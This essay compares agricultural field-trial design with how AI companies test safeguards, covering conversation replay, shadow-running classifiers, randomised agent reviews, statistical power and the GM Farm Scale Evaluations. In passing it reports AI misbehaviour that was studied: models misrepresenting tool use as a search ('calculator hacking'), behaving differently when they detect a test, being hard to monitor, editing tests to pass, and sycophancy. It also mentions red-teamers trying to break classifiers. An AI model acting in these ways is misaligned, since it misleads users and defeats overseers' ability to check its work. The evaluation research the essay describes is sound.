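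Small plots can miss the constraints of a working farm. *Field-scale experiments reveal persistent yield gaps in low-input and organic cropping* (2017) reports a six-year experiment in Michigan on how well small plots predict the yields of whole fields. The plots predicted yields well under conventional management, but low-input and organic fields yielded less than predicted. MSUToday (2017) gives weeds as one reason. Extra tilling can control them on a small plot but may be impractical on a commercial farm without enough labour.

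A safeguard that relies on people could fail in the same way. If staff must read every flagged conversation within an hour, they may keep up with 50 flags a day in a trial but would leave most unread if a full release produced 50,000.

### Replaying logged conversations

With replay, an AI company can put many versions through the same logged conversations, much as a research station tests many varieties on one field. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a large-scale form of it, which has five steps:

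1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close to the live service as the team can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The team fixes the graders' instructions and uses the rate of each kind of misbehaviour as a forecast.
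5. After the release, the same graders go through live conversations, and the team compares the results with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the same 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour they used to study drift. They left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results apply only to the rest of the traffic. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

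The simplest test of a forecast is whether it gets the direction of a change right. For nine kinds of disallowed content, the researchers could compare replay with the prompts that earlier models had handled badly, which OpenAI calls "challenging prompts". Where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right 92 per cent of the time and the challenging prompts 54 per cent, little better than guessing. Half of the challenging prompts' errors in those cases were on extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they gave a forecast of no change three times, which the researchers counted as three errors. The second and fourth rows below leave extremism out.

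| Cases | Replay right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| The same, without extremism | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

A test that every model passes is useless for spotting a change, so the extremism cases count fairly in favour of replay. But without them, there is little evidence that replay is better at predicting the direction of a change.

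Replay also predicted no better than simply assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. A company can't use this pattern to decide when to rely on replay, because it learns which rates have changed only after the release.

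OpenAI registered its forecasts publicly, which makes them harder to adjust in hindsight. It filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and a revised set on 20 April, after improving the replay system but before anyone on the team had looked at the live results. In the comparison with rates estimated from challenging prompts, the March forecasts gave a p-value of 0.13 and the April forecasts gave 0.006. The team then found a mistake that had weakened the challenging-prompt estimates. After they corrected it, the p-value was 0.047, which Williams and colleagues do not treat as confirmation.

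Replay's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies under GPT-5.4, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, in effect an A/A test of the replay system. Because the model and the conversations are the same, any gap between the replayed and live rates, apart from chance, comes from the artificial setting. That setting caused most of the largest errors, including this one. Replay can still reveal a new problem even when its estimate of how common the problem will be is badly wrong. An audit of replayed conversations would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release.

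A model may behave better if it can tell that it is being tested, a problem that crop trials don't have. Replay is much closer to live use in this respect than traditional tests are. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled 5.4 per cent of live conversations as tests, 5.1 per cent of replayed ones and nearly all of the traditional tests.

Replay is harder for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running programs, editing files and searching the web. Letting an unreleased model do these things on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore used a second model to simulate the responses from the agent's tools. At first, a judge model comparing real and simulated runs picked the simulated one as real only 11.6 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give, once the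 simulating model had access to the original run, the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only services.

Outside auditors can use replay too, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64 per cent of the time.

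### Two versions on the same message

In Neyman's urn model, an experimenter sees only one result per plot. Replay removes this limit, at least for single replies, because the company can run both versions on the same message and see both answers. Each message is then a block that contains both arms.

Suppose a company replays the same 100,000 messages through its old and new models. The old model gives 60 harmful replies and the new one gives 40, and both fail on 30 of the messages. Those 30 don't affect the comparison, which leaves 30 messages where only the old model fails and 10 where only the new one does. The difference is 20, with a standard error of about the square root of 30 + 10, or 6.3. If each model had answered a separate set of 100,000 messages, the standard error would have been about the square root of 60 + 40, or 10, and the company would have needed two and a half times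 as many messages to match the paired test's precision. Pairing helps most when the same messages cause trouble for both models, and hardly at all when each model fails on random messages.

The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a paired replay of this kind, using coding tasks from OpenAI staff. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each continued the same tasks, and a monitor graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often in several categories, but nearly all the misbehaviour was minor. The rate at severity 3 was 0.01 per cent for both models, and neither reached severity 4.

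Pairing also cancels replay errors that affect both versions equally, but some errors may affect one version more. In a separate replay of ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the logs had caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other. A company should at least replay both models, because comparing the new model's replayed rate with the old model's live rate would attribute the replay system's errors to the new model.

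OpenAI has since used the method on GPT-6 Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra set off about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, OpenAI also reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that it is harder to infer what the model is doing, for example from its written reasoning. If the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's, Astra's behaviour improved less than the drop in flags suggests.

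A replay of one reply leaves out what the user would have done next. The user's next message in the log responds to the old model's reply, so it may make no sense after the new one. Suppose 100 users ask for something dangerous. The old model gives it to 20 of them and persuades the other 80 to accept a safe alternative. The new model gives it to 10 and bluntly refuses the other 90. In replay, the new model appears to halve the harm. But if 30 of those 90 users reword the request and 10 of them succeed, the new model has given dangerous help to 20 users, the same number as the old one.

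In early experiments, OpenAI simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in its forecasts. This is some evidence that one turn is enough to estimate how often a model misbehaves in conversations like those in the log. It is weaker evidence that one turn is enough to test a safeguard meant to change what users do, because simulated users may not react as real users would.

### Conversations that have already gone wrong

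Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a deliberately harsh form of replay. It takes real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles that users shared through a feedback button, and has a newer model continue them from the middle. Older models had handled some of these conversations badly. The newer model treats their replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so it has difficulty changing course.

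The harsh test showed a much larger difference between models than an easier one did. On single messages that showed a clear risk, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2 per cent of the time and the newer Opus 4.5 98.6 per cent. On the half-finished conversations, the figures were 36 and 91 per cent. Sonnet 4.5, another newer model, scored 73 per cent. Plant breeders similarly infect plots with a disease on purpose, because varieties that look alike on healthy ground may differ greatly in resistance. But an infected plot does not show how often the disease strikes ordinary farms, and Anthropic's test does not measure how often Claude responds well from the start of a conversation.

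A similar test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, had more puzzling results. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10 per cent of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 per cent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent, although all three had scored 70 to 85 per cent lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1 on simulated conversations. Anthropic attributes the low correction rates partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushing back. It also hadn't selected conversations in which the older model had behaved badly, so some of the 90 per cent in which Opus 4.5 didn't correct course may have contained nothing to correct.

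Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a test of two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, using only conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Both did better than their predecessors. Anthropic had trained them on invented conversations about relationships to reduce sycophancy, but it says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from this training, because many other things had changed between models. Measuring that effect would require two copies of a model whose training differed only in those conversations.

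### Shadow running

In shadow running, a classifier scores real traffic at full volume, but its scores don't affect the service. This is similar to a farmer driving a new sprayer over the field with only water in the tank, which shows whether the machine works at full scale but not whether the herbicide kills weeds.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal calculations, checks every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to block. Anthropic ran the system in shadow on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent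 of queries, which would mean 500 refusals per million queries if the system were live.

The number of second checks largely determines how much extra computing the system needs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts this at about 1 per cent when the system is applied to an older model, Claude Opus 4. The number of refusals measures the burden on users. Anthropic calls the 0.05 per cent a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all queries, which would include any real attempts to get weapons information, so it is best read as a rough upper limit on wrongful refusals.

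Anthropic compares this figure with 0.38 per cent for its first classifiers, which came from an earlier period. Cunningham and colleagues also give 0.073 per cent for their version of the older design, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on which figure is used for comparison. Shadow running offers a better comparison because two classifiers can score the same live queries at the same time, and the company can then grade the queries on which they disagree.

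None of these figures measures how much harm the system prevents. Suppose graders read the 500 flagged queries and find that 450 are harmless and 50 are dangerous. The system would have wrongly refused 450 queries per million, but it would not necessarily have prevented 50 harms. The model might have refused some of the 50 by itself. Some users would have reworded their requests until one got through, and others could not have used the answer. To estimate how many dangerous queries the classifier missed, the company would also have to grade a sample of the unflagged queries.

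Anthropic separately had people try to break the system. They found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but it cannot be combined with the flag rate to calculate how many harms the system prevented, because nobody knows how many users of the live service are trying to break it or how skilled they are.

### Randomised checks inside an agent's run

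Replay and shadow running leave out reactions to a safeguard, but an experimenter can study some of these with agents, because an agent reacts to the safeguard in its later steps. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) used this in *Knowing When to Intervene* to find which of an agent's steps are worth checking.

One of their tests used a simulated shop, where an agent looks up accounts and changes orders for simulated customers. Each time the agent proposed an action, such as cancelling an order, software recorded the proposal and everything that had happened so far. It then randomly assigned the action, with equal odds, either to go ahead or to be reviewed first by a stronger model, which could approve it, replace it or ask the customer for more information. The run continued, with a new random assignment for each later action, until the task succeeded or failed.

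The researchers estimated three effects:

- the effect of reviewing one action while later reviews remain random
- the effect of reviewing one action when no later action gets a review
- the effect of always reviewing one type of action, compared with never reviewing anything

Estimating the first effect requires the fewest assumptions. Proposals to cancel an order were randomly assigned to be reviewed or not, so the analyst can compare the success rates of the two groups of runs. Adjusting for predictions based on the earlier part of each run reduces the noise, much as CUPED does with users' past behaviour. Estimating the other two effects requires a statistical model of how the benefit of a review depends on what has happened so far. The third is not simply the sum of the separate effects, because a second review adds nothing if it would catch the same mistake as the first.

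A run can contain many random choices but has only one outcome, so Sawarni and colleagues treated whole runs as the independent units when calculating margins of error. This avoids pseudoreplication.

In the shop, reviews made a small model, GPT-5 nano, more successful overall. The evidence was clear for order cancellations and item changes but inconclusive for payment changes. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing an average look-up made almost no difference, but reviewing look-ups of account details helped. The researchers also tested nine "always review this type" rules. They estimated the benefit of each from the same 2,280 randomised runs, then checked it with 456 new runs that followed the rule. For all nine rules, both estimates were positive and their confidence intervals overlapped. A company could therefore compare many review rules using one randomised data set and save new runs for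 the most promising ones.

On a simulated phone, reviewing the step in which GPT-5 nano converted a date to a timestamp raised the model's score by an estimated 6.9 points (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 12.6). The researchers examined 49 overlapping groups of actions in this setting without correcting for the number of tests. If reviews had no effect, we would still expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero by chance, so the timestamp result is worth testing again in a second experiment.

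The third test measured something closer to harm. After each failed attempt at a coding problem, the agent randomly received either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The encouragement raised the rate of detected violations by 5.7 percentage points when at least 80 per cent of the tests were already passing, but by only 0.3 points when fewer than half were. The effect also seemed larger with one attempt left (9.4 points) than after the first failure (3.3 points), but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that they differ. If a company can't check every step, it probably makes sense to start with agents that have nearly finished.

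All of this work used fairly small models on standard test tasks. Stronger agents may make fewer or different mistakes for a reviewer to catch, and real customers may give up if too many reviews slow the agent down.

### From replay to replicated strips

A company eventually has to involve people to find out how they react to a change. A small live group should be a random sample of users, compared with a control group over the same period. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. Such feedback is useful for finding faults, but chosen partners are not typical of users, just as the keenest farmers in a district are not typical of farmers there.

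Small groups also allow several versions at once. If four wordings of a warning share one control group, the comparisons with the control are most precise when that group is twice as large as each of the others. (In general, the best ratio is the square root of the number of versions.)

Suppose each arm has 10,000 users who hold 20 conversations each, and 12 conversations per 100,000 are harmful without the safeguard. The control group will have about 24 harmful conversations. If the safeguard doubles the rate of harm, the safeguard group will have about 48, a gap of nearly three standard errors. If it prevents a quarter of the harm, the group will have about 18, a gap of less than one standard error. A test of this size would probably detect the doubling, but it could not confirm the one-quarter reduction. It would be even less reliable if a few users accounted for most of the harm.

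A sensible order is to start with the tests that are cheap and affect nobody.

| Stage | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A version that clearly misbehaves more than the current one on the same messages | How users react, and problems too rare to appear in the sample (for OpenAI, below about 1 in 200,000 messages) |
| Shadow running | A safeguard that would interrupt too many people, cost too much or break down at full volume | Whether the interruptions prevent harm |
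| Small live groups | A large rise in common harms, or a strong reaction such as users giving up | Modest benefits, and effects that appear only when whole communities have the safeguard |
| Replicated strips | Ordinary variation between regions or days as the explanation for a difference | Whether the result will hold for later users and models |

Some safeguards can't go through all four stages. Replay works well for a rewritten system prompt but can't test a daily usage limit, which changes what people do rather than what the model replies. Shadow running can still count how many people would reach the limit.

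At each stage, the company should also write down what it expects to see at the next, as OpenAI does with its forecasts. Suppose a classifier running in shadow flags 50 queries per 100,000. The company then lets it block queries for a small live group but keeps it in shadow for a control group. If the flag rate stays at 50 in the control group but rises to 80 in the live group, the extra flags probably come from people resending blocked queries. The company should then count users who make dangerous requests, because repeated attempts to get round the safeguard would raise a count of blocked queries and make the safeguard look more useful.

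## How much replication rare harms require

A live test with 10,000 users in each arm, holding 20 conversations each, is too small to confirm that a safeguard has cut harm by a quarter. If 12 in every 100,000 conversations are harmful without the safeguard, confirming the cut takes about 1.8 million conversations in each arm, nine times the 200,000 in this test. Agronomists do a similar calculation to decide how many plots to sow.

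### Power and sample size

The power of a test is the chance that it gives a statistically significant result when the real effect has a stated size. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects* gives 70 and 80 per cent as common targets in field trials of genetically modified crops. At 80 per cent, a trial misses a real effect of the planned size one time in five. Requiring stronger evidence makes such misses more common unless the trial is also larger. According to the *Power analysis tutorial* from the US Department of Agriculture's Agricultural Research Service, pushing the rate of false positives close to zero drives the rate of missed effects towards 100 per cent.

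For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the number of units needed in each of two arms is roughly:

*n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ is the rate of harm without the safeguard and p₂ the rate with it. z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80 per cent power. They add up to 2.8, so the real difference has to be 2.8 times its standard error. A difference of 1.96 standard errors is only just significant, so a trial planned around that figure would succeed about half the time. Adding 0.84 raises the chance of success to 80 per cent. *One two three portable sample size in agricultural research* argues that all the usual ways of choosing a sample size amount to fixing the standard error.

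When harm is rare, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, and the formula turns into a count of harmful events.

| What the safeguard does | Harmful events needed without it | Harmful events expected with it |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the harm | 47 | 24 |
| Prevents a quarter of it | 220 | 165 |
| Prevents a tenth of it | 1,490 | 1,340 |

These counts are the same whether the harm occurs in one conversation in a thousand or one in a million. The rate only determines how much traffic the company needs in order to collect them.

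### Rare messages in ChatGPT

In its October 2025 account of changes to ChatGPT's mental health responses, OpenAI estimated how often sensitive subjects come up. It said these initial estimates could change materially, and some messages fall into more than one category. The last two columns of the table below show how much traffic a test would need in each arm, assuming that 10 per cent of replies to such messages are unacceptable and that the safeguard halves this. The 10 per cent is invented because OpenAI did not publish the real rate.

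| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Traffic if graders check every message | Traffic if graders check only relevant messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 4.7 million | 4.3 million |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.94 million | 0.86 million |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.6 million | 1.4 million |

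If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, a tenth of the replies to those messages are unacceptable, and the safeguard halves that share, the rate of bad replies is 1 per 100,000 messages without the safeguard and 0.5 with it. The formula then gives 4.7 million messages per arm. If the company first filters out all other messages, the rates become 10 per cent and 5 per cent, and the number needed falls to about 430 relevant messages per arm.

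The filter cuts the number of messages to grade from millions to hundreds, but it hardly reduces the traffic the experiment needs, because finding 430 relevant messages still takes about 4.3 million. The comparison depends on the 40 or so bad replies, and the filter does not make them any more common. If the safeguard prevented a quarter of the bad replies instead of half, each arm would need about 2,000 relevant messages, from 20 million messages of traffic.

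Real filters miss some relevant messages and flag some irrelevant ones. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the filter catches only half of the relevant messages, the experiment needs 8.6 million messages per arm, and its result applies only to the kind of message the filter catches. If three-quarters of the flagged messages are irrelevant, someone has to read about 1,700 messages to find 430 relevant ones.

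The filter must also use only what the user wrote before the safeguard could act. Suppose each arm has 1,000 relevant messages and 100 bad replies, and the safeguard only adds a hotline number to replies that were already acceptable. The company's filter searches the whole exchange for signs of an emergency, including hotline numbers. It selects every exchange with a bad reply in both arms, but only half of the 900 acceptable ones in the control arm and all 900 in the safeguard arm. Bad replies then make up 18 per cent of the control sample and 10 per cent of the safeguard sample, so the safeguard appears to have nearly halved the rate of bad replies when it prevented none.

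Later messages from the same user are no better, since a good early reply may end the conversation or change its course. If the safeguard acts only on messages of this kind, the company can use each user's first relevant message during the test. With 0.07 per cent of weekly users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania, each arm would need about 620,000 users to include 430 such users in a week. A service with 100 million weekly users could manage this, but one with 100,000 would be far too small.

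If the company counts every relevant message instead, it must allow for clustering again. If affected users send five such messages each and the intracluster correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2 and the number of messages required rises from 430 to about 950. The formula also assumes that the company looks at the result only once, at the end, and does not stop early because the figures look good.

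### A rise in refusals that was not significant

An early test of Anthropic's weapons classifiers shows how a small sample can hide an increase in refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype that refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, and an improved version for chemical weapons. They compared refusals with and without the improved classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from the service. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference of 19 conversations. Anthropic reported in its summary of the work that this increase was not statistically significant.

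The smallest rise in refusals that researchers can reliably detect with samples of 5,000 depends on how often the model refuses without the classifiers. If it refuses 1 per cent of the time, two separate samples of 5,000 have 80 per cent power only for a rise of 0.64 points or more. At 2 per cent, the figure is 0.86 points. With a starting rate of 1 per cent, a real rise of 0.38 points would be significant only about 40 per cent of the time, and the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from just below zero to 0.8 points. The data would therefore be compatible with anything from no extra refusals to 8,000 per million conversations. To detect a rise of 0.38 points with 80 per cent power, the researchers would have needed about 13,000 conversations in each sample.

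Sharma and colleagues computed their error bars as if each refusal rate were a simple proportion, but they appear to have run both systems on the same conversations, so a better test was probably available. If the classifiers only added refusals to those the model was already making, all 19 changes went in the same direction. Chance alone would produce this about four times in a million. If the model instead wrote fresh replies for each system, some refusals would also have disappeared, but a net rise of 19 would still be statistically significant unless more than 90 conversations had changed. In either case, the extra refusals were probably not due to chance.

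### The Farm Scale Evaluations

In the late 1990s, seed companies told the UK government that they planned to sell genetically modified (GM) crops that could survive powerful weedkillers. Ecologists worried more about the spraying than the plants. Farmers could spray late, over the growing crop, and kill weeds that other herbicides missed. Insects eat those weeds, and birds eat the insects. The government therefore paid for the Farm Scale Evaluations, a set of trials to measure the effect on wildlife before anyone grew the crops commercially. These trials are about as close as farming has come to a safety test of a product in live use.

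The scientists running the Farm Scale Evaluations began in April 1999. Squire, a member of the team, writes in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* that they spent the first year reviewing old data and concluded that they needed 60 to 75 sites. Each field was a block, with the GM crop in one half and a conventional variety in the other. Farmers managed the GM half as the crop's manufacturer recommended, because the trial tested the crop and its herbicide together. When the halves are randomly assigned separately in each field, 60 fields provide 60 replicates.

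Perry, Rothery and colleagues planned for about 60 fields per crop over three years (*Design, analysis and statistical power of the Farm-Scale Evaluations*, 2003). The team chose farms to cover the range of British geography and farming intensity. For the spring crops, the trials had more than three times the replication of any of 82 comparable ecological experiments. *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks* reuses the data and lists 66 fields of beet, 55 of maize and 66 of spring oilseed rape. Protesters damaged some sites, but according to Squire the losses came nowhere near compromising the replication.

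The scientists aimed for 80 per cent power to detect a 1.5-fold difference, such as 100 beetles in one half of the field and 150 in the other. In early 2003, before any results were out, the campaign group Friends of the Earth attacked this target. It argued that smaller differences could matter ecologically and that the trials would probably miss them (Thomas 2003, *GM trials come a cropper*). It also questioned the power calculation, which assumed random variation of 50 per cent, although the pilot year had shown much more for some species. Les Firbank, who coordinated the trials, replied that nobody could know the power until the data were published, and that the conclusions would come from patterns across many species. The researchers feared that people would read too much into the findings, whichever way they went.

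In the spring crop results, published in October 2003, GM beet and oilseed rape reduced biodiversity in and around the fields, while GM maize increased it (Walgate, *Mixed results in GM crop trial*). Squire attributes the difference to the timing and strength of the herbicides. Farmers growing conventional beet and rape sprayed mostly around sowing, so weeds that came up later survived and set seed, whereas the GM system killed those weeds too. In maize, the conventional herbicides, triazines, were so effective that more weeds survived under the GM system. The changes in weeds also affected the animals that ate them and those animals' predators, but these effects were much smaller than the differences between crop species.

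Clark, Rothery and Perry (2006), in *Farm-Scale Evaluations of spring-sown genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, later checked the trials' statistical power. Random variation averaged 73 per cent. Under the team's log-normal model, that much variation requires nearly twice as many fields as 50 per cent would for the same power. Of the 531 published analyses, 40 per cent had more than 80 per cent power to detect a 1.5-fold effect. With a third fewer fields, that share would probably have halved.

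Clark and colleagues conclude from the data that the original plan was sound. All three also co-wrote the 2003 paper that set out the plan, and the figures support Friends of the Earth more than their conclusion suggests, since most of the analyses missed the target. The trials still succeeded because many of the real effects were large and consistent between rare and abundant species. If GM beet had shown no significant effect, the critics' complaint would have been hard to answer.

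The government's Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE) accepted the results for beet and rape. In January 2004 it warned that growing either crop as in the trials would harm weed populations, according to Times Higher Education's *UK government advisors identify adverse environmental effects in GM crop trial* (2004). BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004) reports that a parliamentary committee called the maize comparison invalid because farmers had sprayed the conventional maize with atrazine, a triazine herbicide that the EU had banned. Squire also says that the maize result might not hold without triazines.

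On 9 March the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that the UK would oppose commercial growing of the GM beet and rape under the management tested in the trials, but would accept GM maize in principle, subject to further conditions (Hansard, 2004). The company behind the maize then pulled out (*Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out*, Liability Risk and Insurance). By April, Scientists for Global Responsibility had welcomed the news that there was no realistic prospect of commercial GM crops in the country for several years (*Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK*, 2004).

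More fields would not have fixed the maize comparison. An AI company would make the same mistake if it spent months comparing a new classifier with an old one it was about to withdraw for other reasons. The control arm should get whatever users would have if the company did not adopt the safeguard.

### Showing that a change is not worse

The trials used difference tests, in which the two treatments are assumed to have the same effect unless there is strong evidence otherwise. A small or noisy trial will nearly always produce weak evidence, which leaves that assumption in place. A company that wants to show a new version is no more dangerous than the old one could therefore appear to do so by testing it on very few people.

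An equivalence test requires evidence that two versions are similar, rather than assuming it. The experimenter chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and assumes that the real difference is bigger. The test succeeds only if the data rule out such a difference, which in practice means that the whole confidence interval lies within the margin on both sides. A non-inferiority test checks only that the new version is not worse by more than the margin. It is usually the right choice for safety, because a much safer new version is not a problem.

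Suppose a company wants to replace a safeguard with a cheaper one and will accept a rise of up to 1 percentage point in the share of replies that are unacceptable. The intervals below are invented 95 per cent confidence intervals for the change in that share.

| Change in unacceptable replies | Difference test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 to +0.6 points | No significant difference | The cheaper safeguard passes |
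| −2 to +3 points | No significant difference | It fails, because a rise of 3 points is still possible |
| +0.2 to +0.8 points | Significantly worse | It passes, because the rise is real but within the margin |
| +1.5 to +3 points | Significantly worse | It fails |

The difference test alone does not distinguish the top two rows. Anthropic's refusal figures would resemble the second row if they were analysed as two separate samples, with a starting rate of 1 per cent and a margin of 0.5 points. The rise would not be statistically significant, but there would also be too little evidence to conclude that it was smaller than the margin.

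Tighter margins require more messages. If 5 per cent of replies to relevant messages are unacceptable under both safeguards, ruling out a rise of 1 percentage point with 80 per cent power takes about 7,500 relevant messages per arm. For messages about psychosis or mania, that requires 75 million messages of traffic. A margin also needs a fixed reference point. If the company compares each release only with the previous one and accepts a rise of up to 1 point, five releases could add 5 points without any of them failing.

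European regulators require tests of both difference and equivalence for GM food crops. *Assessment of genetically modified maize MON 87427 × MON 87460* describes a trial with four replicates at each site. Researchers tested the GM maize for differences from a closely matched conventional maize, and for equivalence to a set of ordinary commercial varieties. The equivalence test has four possible grades, from equivalent to not equivalent. Regulators can then judge a difference against the range found among varieties already on sale. An AI company could similarly compare a new model with the range of its earlier models, although that would be a poor standard if the earlier ones were unsafe.

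A report of no effect should at least state how large an effect the study could have detected. *Clothianidin seed-treatment has no detectable negative impact on honeybee colonies* does this for a trial of an insecticide. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each of a range of effect sizes and found 80 per cent power to detect a change of less than 5 per cent in the number of adult bees, better than the 7 per cent that the European Food Safety Authority asks for. *Performance of honey bee colonies under a long‐lasting dietary exposure* acknowledges that its trial of another insecticide was too small to meet the authority's criteria. Its 714 records came from only ten colonies per treatment and year, each assessed eight times, and it would have needed about 15 colonies.

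Many studies do not state their statistical power. According to *A statistical simulation model for field testing of non-target organisms*, the power of GM crop trials is often unknown, partly because researchers have not thought hard enough beforehand about which outcomes they are testing. An AI company can avoid this by writing down its main outcome, margin and sample size before the test starts.

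### More sites and more seasons

Adding sites usually increases statistical power more than taking more measurements at each site. *Designing on-farm trials* gives the example of a trial that aims to raise the zinc content of wheat by about 10 per cent. With 20 farms, the trial would have slightly more than an even chance of detecting the effect. It would need about 50 farms to reach 80 per cent power and 60 to reach 90. For teff, an Ethiopian cereal, about 25 farms are enough. A sample size borrowed from another crop, or another kind of harm, can therefore be wrong by a factor of two, so it is worth collecting pilot data on the actual outcome.

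Seasons matter for the same reason. Suppose a safeguard reduces unacceptable replies by 5 percentage points on average, but its effect varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 2 points. A company that grades 430 relevant messages per arm in one month has a sampling error of 1.8 points. As an estimate of the long-run average, though, the result has a standard error of 2.7 points, because that month may be unusual. Grading 100 times as many messages in the same month reduces it only to 2.0. Spreading the original 430 over four months brings it to 2.1, practically the same gain for one per cent of the grading. (Four months still give only a rough idea of how much the effect varies.)

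Waiting for data to build up has its own dangers. Monsanto calculated that it needed 2,500 questionnaires from farmers growing its GM maize MON 810 to detect unexpected harm. According to *Annual post‐market environmental monitoring (PMEM) report*, it took ten years to pass that number, reaching 2,627. The analysis of the 2015 questionnaires found no unexpected harm, but an average year supplied only about a tenth of the sample Monsanto considered necessary. European regulators had asked for an analysis of all ten years together, but Monsanto left it out of the report, saying it planned to publish the results in a journal.

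Even a large monitoring dataset lacks a control group. In a report on monitoring GM crops after approval, ACRE notes that existing wildlife surveys can rarely identify causes, because so many things change on farmland at once.

### Grading the riskiest traffic more heavily

Filtering for relevant messages is an extreme form of enriched sampling, in which the company grades risky traffic at a higher rate than the rest. It can still estimate the rate of harm across the whole service if it knows what share of traffic each group makes up:

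*overall rate = sum over all groups of (share of traffic × rate of harm in the group)*

Sharma and colleagues' study includes a small example of enrichment. Besides the random Claude.ai sample, they picked 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the public collection. The model refused 3.6 per cent of these without classifiers, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4 per cent. That is 34 extra refusals in 1,000, compared with 19 in 5,000 in the random sample, so the effect on people with chemistry questions is much easier to see. If chemistry made up 2 per cent of a service's conversations, these extra refusals would add about 0.07 percentage points to the overall refusal rate.

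Reweighting works badly when the filter misses a lot of the harm. Suppose an arm has 10 million messages and 200 harmful replies. A filter flags 10,000 messages, which account for 100 of the harmful replies. The company can grade only 10,000 messages in all, and a plain random sample of that size would most likely contain no harmful replies. So the company grades 5,000 flagged messages and 5,000 unflagged ones.

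The company finds about 50 harmful replies among the flagged messages it grades. Each of those messages stands for two, which gives an estimate of 100. Each unflagged message it grades stands for about 2,000. In 19 tests out of 20, the company finds no harmful replies among the unflagged messages it grades, so its estimate for the whole arm is about 100, half the true number. In the other test it finds one, and the estimate rises to about 2,100. Over many repetitions the estimates average out to the true number, but each individual estimate is far from it.

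The comparison within the flagged group is much more dependable. If the safeguard halves the harm there, the company will find about 50 harmful replies in the arm without it and 25 in the arm with it, a gap of nearly three standard errors. The company should report that result separately and say that it knows little about the rest of the traffic.

Reweighting requires knowing each message's chance of selection. Nobody knows this for OpenAI's hard mental health tests, so the failure rate on those tests can't be converted into a rate for live traffic.

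### Catastrophes too rare for any trial

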